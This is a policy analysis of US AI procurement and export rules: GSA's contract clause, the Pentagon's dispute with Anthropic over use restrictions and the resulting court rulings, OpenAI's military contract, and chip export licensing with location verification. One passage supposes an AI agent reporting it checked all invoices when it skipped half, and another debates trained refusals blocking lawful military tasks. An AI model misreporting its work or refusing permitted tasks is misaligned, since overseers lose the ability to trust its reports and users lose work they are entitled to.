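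Suppliers must also keep the data on agreed premises or in services authorised under the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), unless the contracting officer agrees otherwise. Under FedRAMP, a cloud provider documents how its service meets a standard list of security controls, such as encryption and access logs, and an independent assessor usually tests them. Other agencies can then reuse the results instead of repeating the review, while the provider keeps reporting on the service's security.

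A FedRAMP authorisation covers a service in operation, unlike Windows NT's C2 rating, which excluded networked machines. But the authorisation covers the service's security, not the quality of the model's answers, so an authorised service can run a model that gives false or dangerous advice.

### Notices and records

If someone steals an agency's prompts from a supplier, the contractor has 72 hours from discovery to report it to the contracting officer and to CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. It must send daily updates until it resolves the incident, and preserve the evidence for 90 days. Since September, a report that the supplier already files under FedRAMP can satisfy the reporting requirement if it contains substantially the same information and the contracting officer receives it at the same time. Because the rule takes its definition of an incident from information security, the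 contractor would probably have nothing to report if a chatbot gave a hundred benefit claimants wrong advice without any breach of data.

The requirements to give notice of model changes relate more closely to safety in the wider sense. Developers can replace a cloud-hosted model without the customer doing anything, so an agency may learn little about the new model from its tests of the old one. Contractors must give 30 days' notice before they add or replace a model. If the developer retires a model, the contractor must notify the agency within five business days of learning about it. These provisions give an agency a chance to check whether the new model is as safe as the old one, but they do not require it to be.

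The clause's human oversight terms require "commercially reasonable means" for officials to intervene and to trace what a system did. When a system searches documents or acts as an agent, it must provide a summary of the steps it records. An official could see, for example, that an agent searched a database, opened two invoices and drafted a payment. The June draft called for a summary of the system's reasoning, but MeriTalk notes that the final text expressly excludes an explanation of the model's internal reasoning. The final requirement is weaker, but an official can check whether a supplier meets it. Suppliers can log a system's steps with ordinary software, even though nobody has a dependable way to show why a model chose one answer over another.

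Contractors must also disclose whether anyone has modified a model at a foreign government's request or to comply with foreign requirements. This could reveal censorship or hidden bias. The requirement also applies to safety measures added to satisfy European law, though it does not forbid them. The March wording was broader and covered changes made to comply with any framework outside the US federal government, which, read literally, included California's laws.

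### Contractors that do not control the model

The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) objected that contractors cannot guarantee a model's neutrality or compel its developer to disclose the steps it takes. The Business Software Alliance (2026), which represents business software makers, complained that its members cannot "flow up" requirements to model developers. The clause covered measures that the contractors it bound did not control.

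GSA responded by making most duties depend on whether a party possesses data. A contractor must now pass the clause's requirements on only to subcontractors that handle government data. An Nvidia executive quoted by FedScoop had argued for this over the summer.

This rule works well for data security, because whoever holds the data can protect it. It works less well for a model's behaviour. If an integrator downloads a model with public weights and runs it on its own servers, the developer never touches government data and takes on no duties. Yet the developer knows best how it trained the model and which faults it found. The integrator can test the model and restrict what it does, but it can disclose that information only if the developer has shared it.

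### False claims

The False Claims Act gives contractors a reason to do what they promised even when the contracting officer never checks. A contractor that knowingly submits a false claim for federal money owes three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth. Private citizens, often employees, can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the proceeds. For example, an engineer who knows that the contractor never switched on a promised logging system could sue.

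The invented bidder from the first section shows how much this can matter. It stood to earn $0.35 million more by writing a logging policy and ignoring it than by running the logging. Suppose that a court would put the government's loss from the missing logs at $5 million, which the Act triples to $15 million. If p is the chance that someone exposes the firm, faking no longer pays when

p × 15 > 0.35

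or when p exceeds about 2.3%. Even a slim chance that an employee comes forward is enough, before counting penalties or lost contracts.

The threat is strongest for promises specific enough to be proved false. It is much easier to prove that a contractor missed a 72-hour deadline than that it failed to make "reasonable efforts" to train an accurate model. The June draft's unqualified duty to ensure neutrality would have exposed contractors to claims over model behaviour they could not control. Participants at GSA's July listening session also objected that the bias terms lacked objective standards (Alston & Bird, 2026). The final wording removes much of contractors' exposure to such claims, and with it much of the legal pressure to make models more truthful.

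The 'data deletion' requirement changed in the same way, but less. The March draft required contractors to certify in writing that they had deleted government data, while the final clause requires them to document the deletion. GSA's rules bar it from demanding certifications unless a statute allows them, which may explain the change. A contractor can still be liable without signing a certificate. In 2016 the Supreme Court held that a bill can be false if it describes the goods or services but leaves out a breach that matters to payment. The Court also held that when the government knows of a breach and pays anyway, the payment is strong evidence that the breach did not matter. Agencies that waive requirements, as they did with computer security in the 1980s, therefore also weaken any later lawsuit.

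### Dangerous capabilities and alignment

The March draft required documents on a model's known biases, limitations and performance. It did not require tests of whether the model could help a user make a weapon or break into a computer network, or evidence that the model pursues the aims its developer intended. Published accounts of the later versions report no such requirements either. A system card may include such results, but the March draft required only existing commercial documentation, so a developer that had never run the tests would have had no results to provide.

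This omission is defensible for dangerous capabilities. A tax office that buys a writing assistant hardly changes the chance that somebody else will misuse the same model to build a weapon. Contracting officers also lack the expertise to judge a biology test, and having each of them try would be wasteful. If the government wants the tests, one technical body could run them once per model and let every agency rely on the result, much as FedRAMP does for cloud security.

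The case for asking about alignment is stronger, at least for AI agents. If an agent that processes invoices reports that it has checked them all when it skipped half, the purchasing agency bears the loss, so it has the same reason to care as any other customer. A record of the agent's steps would help officials catch the problem afterwards, but evidence of how the agent behaves when nobody is watching would be more useful before the purchase.

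GSA could gather some of that evidence without changing the clause. GSA reserves the right to run automated tests for bias, truthfulness, safety and any other factor it chooses. How useful these tests are depends on whether GSA has staff who can design them well and whether it acts on the results. The drafts would also let GSA keep its benchmarks largely secret. The Association for Competitive Technology (2026) asked GSA to describe the benchmarks when it signs a contract and to give suppliers time to fix failures. Secrecy makes it harder for suppliers to train a model just to pass the tests, much as critics feared teachers would teach to the test in Holmstrom and Milgrom's example. But a supplier that does not know what GSA measures has little reason to improve any particular aspect of safety.

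### Effects on suppliers so far

It is too early to tell whether the clause has changed what suppliers build. Law firms' advice in 2026 mostly covered preparation, such as updating supplier agreements and planning how to export data. Many of the duties, including limits on training with customer data and notice of security breaches, resemble what large businesses want from a software vendor. A supplier that already offers these terms to private customers may need little more than new paperwork for GSA.

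So far, suppliers have influenced the rule more clearly than the rule has influenced suppliers. GSA received more than 75 comments over the summer, and in the final text it relaxed its requirements on neutrality, the record of steps and subcontractors. It probably dropped some demands because nobody could meet them, and in other cases settled for what vendors already did. Vendors had a sound technical objection to explaining a model's reasoning, but the narrower definition of a reportable incident mainly saves them work.

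On 28 October, MeriTalk (2026) reported a later purchase that bears on use restrictions: GSA had expanded its government-wide deal for Anthropic's Claude models and replaced introductory per-user prices with charges based on use. The dispute with the Pentagon evidently had not shut Anthropic out of the civilian market. Anthropic's income from the deal now depends more on how much agencies use its models, so agencies' preferences about safety measures may come to matter more to the company. There would be better evidence that the clause itself has an effect if a supplier built a feature for agencies, such as a detailed record of an agent's steps, before offering it to anyone else.

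## The Pentagon, Anthropic and OpenAI: limits on use in military contracts

GSA stopped asking for the right to use AI systems for any lawful purpose after suppliers objected. The Pentagon made nearly the same demand of Anthropic and refused to drop it. Anthropic kept two restrictions on military use of its Claude models, and the Pentagon shut the company out of defence work as a "supply chain risk". The same day, OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon that allows all lawful purposes but leaves OpenAI in charge of several technical safeguards.

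### How the agreement broke down

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. The fullest account of later events is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), which sets out the undisputed facts. The Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, used a version called Claude Gov from March 2025. In July 2025 the department awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

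Anthropic's usage policy for the military was already looser than its commercial one. It allowed offensive cyber operations, analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection, but it forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks people without a human decision.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform, and officials asked Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with permission "for all lawful uses". Anthropic kept only its restrictions on autonomous killing and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department's negotiator, Under Secretary Emil Michael, that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing. He also argued that surveillance law did not anticipate AI. For example, an agency might lawfully buy millions of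 location records from a data broker, and a model could quickly turn them into histories of individual people's movements.

On 9 January 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term in every department contract for AI services. He met Amodei on 24 February, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic three days to accept the term. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

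The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. He signed the formal designations on 3 March, relying on a four-page risk memo that Michael had written the day before. On 4 March Michael was still sending Amodei draft contract language and wrote that the two sides were "very close".

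### Two statutes with different results

Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. Congress passed the older one, 10 U.S.C. 3252, in 2010 because it feared that suppliers might slip counterfeit parts or malicious code into military systems. It defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" might sabotage a national security system, maliciously add an unwanted function to it, "or otherwise subvert" it. The secretary must also determine in writing that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and must tell Congress which alternatives he considered.

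On 27 August Lin ruled that Anthropic did not fit this definition. She read it as covering covert acts and hacks, whereas Anthropic had stated its terms openly. She found no sign that the department had considered anything less intrusive, such as ending the contract. The department's own regulations call for the under secretary for intelligence to write a risk assessment, but Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time, wrote it instead.

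Lin also held that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public statements and had denied it a chance to respond beforehand. The government's lawyers conceded that no statute authorised Hegseth's ban on contractors doing unrelated business with Anthropic.

The second law, 41 U.S.C. 4713, was passed in 2018. It covers acts by "any person", and its list of acts ends with "or otherwise manipulate" instead of the older law's "subvert". Anthropic challenged this designation in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. In April the court declined to suspend it while the case went on. MeriTalk's *Federal Court Denies Anthropic’s Bid to Temporarily Block DOD Blacklisting* reports that the judges weighed a financial risk to one company against judicial management of military supplies during a war, and sided with the government.

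The court upheld the designation 2–1 on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas held for the majority that Anthropic had manipulated Claude by training it not to perform certain tasks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. Katsas took "manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control". On that reading, a supplier's good faith is no defence, because the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", a line that The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* quotes from the company's later petition.

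Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, applying the old principle of interpretation that a general word at the end of a list takes its meaning from the specific words before it. A courthouse ban on "knives, guns and other objects", for example, would not cover umbrellas. She argued that "otherwise manipulate" follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", so it should cover only subversive or deceptive acts. Under a broader reading, she argued, a contractor must "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

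Henderson's worry has some basis. National Law Review points out that a software company that can cut off customers who don't pay, or push updates, could also count as a risk under the majority's reading. The secretary would still have to find that exclusion was necessary and that no less intrusive measure would do. But the majority deferred heavily on that point too, accepting that the Pentagon could make a "clean break" with Anthropic because reviewing every system that used Claude would be slow and costly.

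The two courts agree more than the results suggest. Katsas accepted that Lin could reasonably find no bad motive, and he thought the wording of the 2010 law required a bad motive. The courts disagree about why the government acted. Lin concluded that it was retaliating for Anthropic's public criticism. Because the Pentagon had tolerated the company's advocacy for years and had kept negotiating, the majority concluded that the government was responding to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term.

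Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to rehear the case because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in November, and the full court had not announced a decision.

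### The military's argument about reliability

A commander has to know in advance whether a system will work. Katsas wrote that the department reasonably feared that a "critical defense system" might "fail to engage". For example, a ship might have seconds to shoot down a group of incoming aircraft and missiles. If a model in its defence system had learned to avoid autonomous killing, it might refuse to fire even though Anthropic would have approved. Refusals learned in training have no written boundary that a buyer can inspect, and testing cannot cover every situation that arises in war.

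Contract terms can also cause delay. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had offered exceptions to their restrictions if the department phoned for permission in real time. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Amodei told the department that Anthropic did not object to that use. Still, an officer planning an operation cannot count on a quick and favourable answer. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the court's majority on the "deeply sobering prospect" of constrained models shutting down and causing operations to fail.

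The argument also concerns democratic accountability. AFPI, an advocacy group that filed a brief supporting the government, accepts that a company may refuse the military's business but objects to a company becoming embedded in military systems while keeping a veto over lawful operations. This objection does not depend on one's view of Anthropic's two restrictions, because another supplier might forbid the use of its model to defend a particular ally, and voters could not remove that supplier's executives.

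Parts of this case have good replies. Anthropic cannot see, change or shut down a model once it is running on the department's systems. To change its behaviour, the company has to train a new model, which the department and its cloud providers test before use. The government first warned that Anthropic might interfere during an operation, then argued instead that a new version could arrive "poisoned". Lin noted that the government had conceded Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The remaining concern therefore applies to every supplier.

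Anthropic's case for the weapons restriction is also about reliability, but its concern is that a model will fire when it shouldn't, whereas the Pentagon's is that a model will fail to fire when needed. A restriction makes failures to fire more likely and mistaken firing less likely, so its value depends on the weapon. It may be harmful in a system that shoots down missiles over open sea and valuable in one that picks out people in a city. The Pentagon's reliability argument is much weaker against the surveillance restriction, because a refusal to track Americans would rarely stop a weapon from working.

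Reliability is a good reason to choose another supplier but a weaker reason for a designation. The department did have an argument for the designation, since ending the direct contract might not have kept Claude out of weapon systems if another contractor's product included it. Lin answered that Michael's memo never mentioned this problem and that ordinary procurement rules seem able to handle risky subcontractors.

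### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI published its account and the main contract language in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The company claims three red lines: Anthropic's two and a ban on high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. The table compares the two companies' terms. The entries for Anthropic come mostly from Lin's order and those for OpenAI from the company's own account.

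| Measure | Anthropic | OpenAI | Who can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic surveillance | Ban on mass surveillance of Americans. The department refused it | Ban on intentional surveillance of Americans, "consistent with applicable laws". The department accepted it | With Claude, only the department. With OpenAI's models, OpenAI in part |
| Autonomous weapons | Ban on lethal autonomous warfare. The department refused it | Ban where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. The department accepted it | As above |
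| Where the model runs | On systems that Anthropic cannot access | In the cloud only, never on devices such as drones | OpenAI and the department |
| Classifiers | A monitor scores requests for risk but cannot block them, and Anthropic cannot see the scores | OpenAI runs and updates them | With Claude, the department. With OpenAI's models, OpenAI |
| Supplier's staff | Respond to feedback but cannot see requests | Cleared engineers help the department, with safety researchers involved | OpenAI and the department |
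| Refusals learned in training | Present to some degree. The court majority counted them as manipulation | Present. OpenAI supplies no model without safety training | Anyone who can test the model |

Anthropic's two restrictions were legal promises with no technical enforcement, and Anthropic had no means of checking whether the Pentagon complied. This reversed the usual procurement problem, in which the buyer struggles to check the supplier. The restrictions still had some value, because government lawyers read contracts and an official who knew of a breach could report it. The Pentagon's determination to remove the restrictions also suggests that it expected to be bound by them.

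OpenAI has more ways to notice misuse, but its contract forbids less. The weapons clause applies only where some law or policy already requires human control, so it adds little where the department's policy lets a weapon act without that control. OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies as they stand today, and that a later change would not loosen it. However, the only policy cited with a date in the published language is a 2023 directive on autonomous weapons, and the sentence that cites it calls for testing, not human control.

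The surveillance clause is stricter, partly because of a change OpenAI announced on 2 March. The new text rules out deliberate tracking of Americans, including through personal data bought from commercial brokers, which was close to Anthropic's concern. The department also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. Because the clause includes the words "consistent with applicable laws", it is debatable whether it forbids anything that the law allows.

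OpenAI's technical controls have gaps as well. The company argues that fully autonomous weapons need a model on the device, which its cloud-only terms exclude. That is true of a drone that must keep working after it loses its radio link, but a weapon that stays connected could in principle receive its targets from a model in a data centre. A classifier can recognise a request to identify faces in a crowd, but it will often be unable to tell whether the people are Americans or whether a court has approved the search. The controls therefore depend heavily on what the cleared staff see and whom they can report it to.

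It is hard for outsiders to judge whether these controls work in operation, because the evidence is OpenAI's own description. Amodei called the agreement's safety layer "safety theater" in an internal memo that reached the press, though he was writing about a rival that had just won the work his company had lost. OpenAI says it could end the contract if the government breaks the terms. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes OpenAI's principles of July 2026, which state the three exclusions without the legal qualifications in the contract.

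Less is known about the terms other suppliers accepted. Hegseth's January memo required all of the department's AI contracts to allow "any lawful use", and he told Anthropic that his other vendors had never raised the company's concerns. OpenAI says some other developers had reduced their technical guardrails for national security work and relied mainly on usage policies. It asked the department to offer OpenAI's terms to every developer, but the request does not show that any other developer accepted them.

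The department found substitutes for Claude. Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that by September the department was about to finish moving its classified AI work off Anthropic's models and had begun to use models tuned for the military. This tuning may have improved performance on military tasks, reduced refusals or both.

### Do the rules favour technical controls?

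The contrast between the two companies suggests that procurement law penalises suppliers for restricting how their products are used but tolerates technical controls. Michael's own explanation supports this. He said on CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic remained a risk because of what its terms of service forbid, as quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). His examples were battlefield management and weapons development, a much broader list than the two restrictions Anthropic had insisted on.

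The D.C. Circuit's reasoning supports the opposite conclusion. A contract term alone does not change how a product works, and the majority found manipulation in the training. Katsas wrote that the department had reason to worry because Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training". Lin, by contrast, treated it as undisputed that Anthropic could not technically enforce its military usage policy. Both statements can be true, since a developer can train refusals into a model before delivery but have no control over it afterwards.

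There is little evidence that trained refusals had obstructed the military. The majority mentioned tasks that Claude had declined for government users, but the only such episode in Lin's order involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian health agency. In 2025 the agency was using the ordinary commercial model, which refused some of its requests, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

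On the majority's reading, OpenAI's classifiers look at least as vulnerable as Anthropic's training. OpenAI can update them while the military is using the model, which Anthropic could never do with Claude Gov. If "manipulate" means "control", a classifier that blocks a request easily qualifies, but the department has chosen not to object. GSA's March draft differed again, apparently forbidding separate classifiers but not trained refusals. A developer comparing these rules could not tell which kind of limit is legally safe.

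A narrower explanation fits better, which is that the department rejects limits that let a supplier overrule it on lawful operations but accepts limits phrased as existing law. OpenAI's surveillance and weapons clauses both rely on legal authorities the government already recognises. This does not explain everything, though, because OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its safeguards, which could let it block a lawful request. Either the department expects OpenAI to use that discretion sparingly, or the two sides understand the agreement differently.

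### Politics and bargaining

There is strong evidence that politics affected the outcome. Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company", and Hegseth accused it of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling". In the same week, Hegseth threatened both to declare Claude essential to national security and to declare it a danger. In April, while the designations were under challenge, White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together on Mythos, Anthropic's model for finding security flaws, and news reports said that the NSA had begun to use it. The meeting and the reported use are hard to reconcile with a sincere fear of sabotage.

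In autumn 2025, before the quarrel with Anthropic became public, Pentagon officials demanded that the military be allowed all lawful uses of the company's AI. Hegseth extended the demand to all suppliers in January 2026. Anthropic then lost its place after refusing the term, and OpenAI gained one after accepting it. This sequence would be expected if the rule selected against use restrictions.

The rule seems enough to explain why Anthropic lost its contract. Even Lin accepted that the department could choose another vendor. Politics better explains the designations and the attempted boycott, which went far beyond what the department needed to do to stop using Claude. Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, also notes that the department bypassed ordinary procurement channels and used a rarely invoked statute.

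Bargaining may account for some of OpenAI's better result. OpenAI closed its deal on the day the Pentagon cut off Anthropic, the first developer to put advanced models on classified networks. The department therefore had an urgent reason to be flexible, and OpenAI could offer the phrase "all lawful purposes" that Hegseth had publicly demanded. With only two companies to compare, it is impossible to say how much of the result came from the timing, OpenAI's technical controls or its standing with the administration. If another supplier quietly refused the "all lawful purposes" term and the department merely bought elsewhere, Anthropic's public criticism would look like the main cause of its designation.

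In the decision rule from the first section, v was negative for Anthropic's restrictions, and the designations raised the stake far above the value of the contract. The company told Lin's court that the full measures could cut its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related customers by 50 to 100 percent, and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Anthropic kept the restrictions anyway. Amodei had said he could not "in good conscience" drop them, and conviction is the simplest explanation, though the company may also have valued its reputation with staff and other customers.

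Anthropic could afford this choice. The D.C. Circuit noted reports that the company's valuation had risen above $900 billion since the exclusion. A start-up that sold mainly to the military would probably have had to give in or close. A supplier can also lose more business than the designation formally covers. The designation bars contractors from using Claude "as part of the performance of" a defence contract, and National Law Review says it is unclear whether that includes an accounting tool that supports the whole company. Some contractors may remove Anthropic's products entirely because of this uncertainty.

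## Export licences for AI chips and the conditions attached to them

GSA and the Pentagon could set terms only for AI they bought themselves, whereas export licensing also covers sales between private companies. The US government has applied AI export licensing mostly to chips, because training an advanced model takes thousands of them and one American company, Nvidia, designs most of them. A licence can therefore impose conditions on a foreign data centre that American officials would otherwise have no power over.

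### How a chip comes under control

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, keeps the list of controlled items. AI chips belong to class 3A090, mainly because of their total processing performance (TPP). TPP is the number of trillions of operations a chip can perform per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H200 performs about 1,980 trillion eight-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800 (1,980 × 8).

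Whether a controlled chip needs a licence depends on where it is going, who will use it and for what. The exporter applies to BIS, which consults other departments. BIS normally refuses applications reviewed under a "presumption of denial", but applicants have a real chance under "case-by-case review". The controls still apply after delivery, so a buyer may also need a licence to resell the chip abroad or pass it to another firm in the same country.

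BIS can attach conditions by requiring the applicant to certify particular facts. It can also exempt buyers that meet a standard from individual licences. It did this through the validated end-user programme for data centres, which began in 2024. BIS vetted an operator once, and suppliers could then ship chips to it without a licence for each order.

### The diffusion rule

Days before President Biden left office in January 2025, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) extended these controls to most of the world. It created a worldwide licence requirement for advanced chips and updated the validated end-user programme, as Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* (2025) explains. It also set security requirements for storing the chips, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence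 Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). Operators risked losing their supply of chips if they failed to meet BIS's conditions, so they had a strong reason to invest in security.

The rule also created class 4E091, which covered the unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. A developer could need a licence to copy such weights to a data centre abroad, just as it could to ship chips. Because the threshold was based on the amount of computing used in training, a model's safety test results did not affect whether it needed a licence.

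Firms had until 15 May 2025 to comply, according to Faegre Drinker's *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025). That month, after protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The rule remained in the regulations until 19 November 2026, when a new rule rescinded most of it, including class 4E091, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that the new rule also abolished the validated end-user programme for data centres.

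### Conditions on selling the H200 to China

In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell H200 chips to China in exchange for a 25% fee to the US government (JD Supra, 2026). BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) carried this out on 15 January. It moved chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a limited memory speed from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, if the applicant makes nine certifications. The table groups these by subject.

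| Subject | What the applicant certifies | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Supply | Exports will not delay American orders, and China will get at most half as much computing power from the product as US customers | Shipment data |
| Performance | The chips are no more powerful than the application states | An independent US laboratory tests a sample from each shipment |
| Users | No military, weapons or blacklisted user will get the chips or use them remotely | The buyer's screening procedures and a list of remote users in China and seven other places |
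| Trained models | A buyer that rents out the chips will not pass weights trained on them to undisclosed users | Assurances obtained through the buyer |
| Physical security | What protection the buyer has | A description |

The laboratory test, the most demanding of these checks, is meant to ensure that the chips are weak enough to export. The Bureau of Industry and Security promised tests of "performance and security" in a press release, but under the rule the laboratory has to confirm four performance figures and no security features.

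The physical security condition is much looser. The rule's summary refers to "sufficient security procedures", but the detailed text requires only a description of them and sets no minimum. BIS expected 100 more applications a year and 28.3 more hours of paperwork in total, or about 17 minutes per application. That estimate presumably excludes the work behind the paperwork, but it gives no reason to expect a thorough review.

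BIS reserves the right to check the certifications by any method it chooses, but an American official cannot easily inspect a data centre in Shanghai. The applicant would be held responsible for a false certificate but does not run the data centre. A buyer could claim to have adopted these measures without carrying them out, and BIS might never find out.

The rule has had little chance to change what buyers do. Nvidia told investors in November that it had stopped selling licensed H200s, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*.

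### Renting instead of buying

Firms responded more visibly to what the licences did not cover. As BIS tightened its limits on exports to China in the early 2020s, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of advanced AI chips. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the best chips but apparently could rent time on them in data centres elsewhere. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had once advised that providing computing capacity was not an export, because the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology.

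The November 2026 rule ended this arrangement for large users. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo, or to their foreign subsidiaries. That equals about 750 H200s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, 750 H200s would need more than ten years to perform the 10²⁶ operations that defined class 4E091. The threshold therefore allows small projects but not the training of the largest models, unless a customer combines capacity from several unconnected data centres.

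Suppliers must find out who owns a data centre's customers. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) expects suppliers to keep records of the data centre's own checks and to treat an operator's refusal to answer as a warning sign that they must resolve before shipping. The duty also covers chips already installed if their use later changes.

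BIS now says that renting AI chips to Chinese companies has been unlawful since 2023, but many operators had evidently read the earlier rules differently. The law firm WilmerHale questions whether BIS has the authority to regulate such services, because BIS had backed a bill to give it that power.

### Finding a chip by timing its reply

Customer records are of little use if the chips have left the building. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) described advanced chips as straightforward to smuggle, partly because nobody could tell where a chip was after export. Location verification is a technical check on this. The method set out in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) uses "landmark" servers in known places. With a signed reply, it works like this:

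1. The manufacturer puts a secret key in the chip and records the matching public key.
2. A landmark server sends the chip a random number and starts a timer.
3. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back.
4. The server stops the timer and uses the public key to confirm that this chip signed this number. A recording of an earlier reply would fail.
5. The server converts the delay into a maximum distance. Other servers do the same, and the chip must be somewhere within range of all of them.

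No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km per millisecond. If c is the speed of light and t is the time for the round trip, the distance d is at most

d ≤ c·t / 2

Suppose a server in Singapore receives a valid reply from a chip 4 milliseconds after sending it a request. Light travels about 300 km per millisecond and the signal has to go both ways, so the chip is no more than 300 × 4 / 2 = 600 km away. The Chinese island of Hainan is about 2,000 km from Singapore, and a reply from there would take at least 13 milliseconds, so the chip cannot be in Hainan or on the Chinese mainland. Light travels about a third more slowly in optical fibre, so the chip is probably within 400 km.

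If congestion delays the same chip's reply to 30 milliseconds, the reply shows only that the chip is within 4,500 km of the server, about the distance from Singapore to Beijing. The server would then have to repeat the check, or a closer server would have to run it.

Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best. At the speed of light, that corresponds to a timing error of about a fifth of a millisecond. Accuracy of 20 miles is enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but not Singapore from Johor Bahru, the Malaysian city across the strait.

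### Tampering, privacy and back doors

A smuggler can hide a chip's location by routing its traffic along a detour. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) also warns that a fast private line can make a distant chip look close if the checker assumes ordinary internet speeds. For example, a chip 1,000 km away on a direct fibre could reply in 10 milliseconds. A checker who assumed that signals cover only 100 km per millisecond would place it within 500 km. Using the speed of light as the limit prevents this mistake but makes the estimate less precise.

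An attacker who took over a landmark server could falsify the times it records. Someone who extracted a chip's secret key could use an ordinary computer at the approved address to answer for it while the chip ran elsewhere. The paper's remedies include a central register of chips and their locations, and many landmark servers near countries where smuggling is likely. These measures would make deception harder but not impossible.

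The privacy objection depends on what the chip reports. A timed reply reveals little more than the chip's rough location, but software that also records how busy the processors are could show when a customer is training a model. Neoclouds, companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, may not want Nvidia to have that information about their clients.

The fear of back doors is strongest for chips that can change how they operate based on their location. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* considers chips that restrict their own operation in a forbidden country. A hostile government or criminal who took control of that function could shut down lawful users' chips. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected back doors in its H20 chip, and Nvidia denied that there were any. Checking a chip's location by timing its signed reply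 does not require a remote off switch, so the risk of back doors is mainly an argument for keeping location checks separate from shutdown functions.

### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's own software

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. According to its sponsors, as reported in Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, the bill would require location verification and reports of suspected smuggling. A House committee passed a looser version in March 2026. It gave the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips, but periodic audits or inventories could qualify instead of timed replies.

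The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved this version of the Chip Security Act 42–0, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). The bill did not require location tracking or remote shut-off, accepted existing business practices and allowed waivers. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) that operators can prepare for periodic inspections. A smuggler could borrow chips for the day of the audit, so surprise visits are much more useful.

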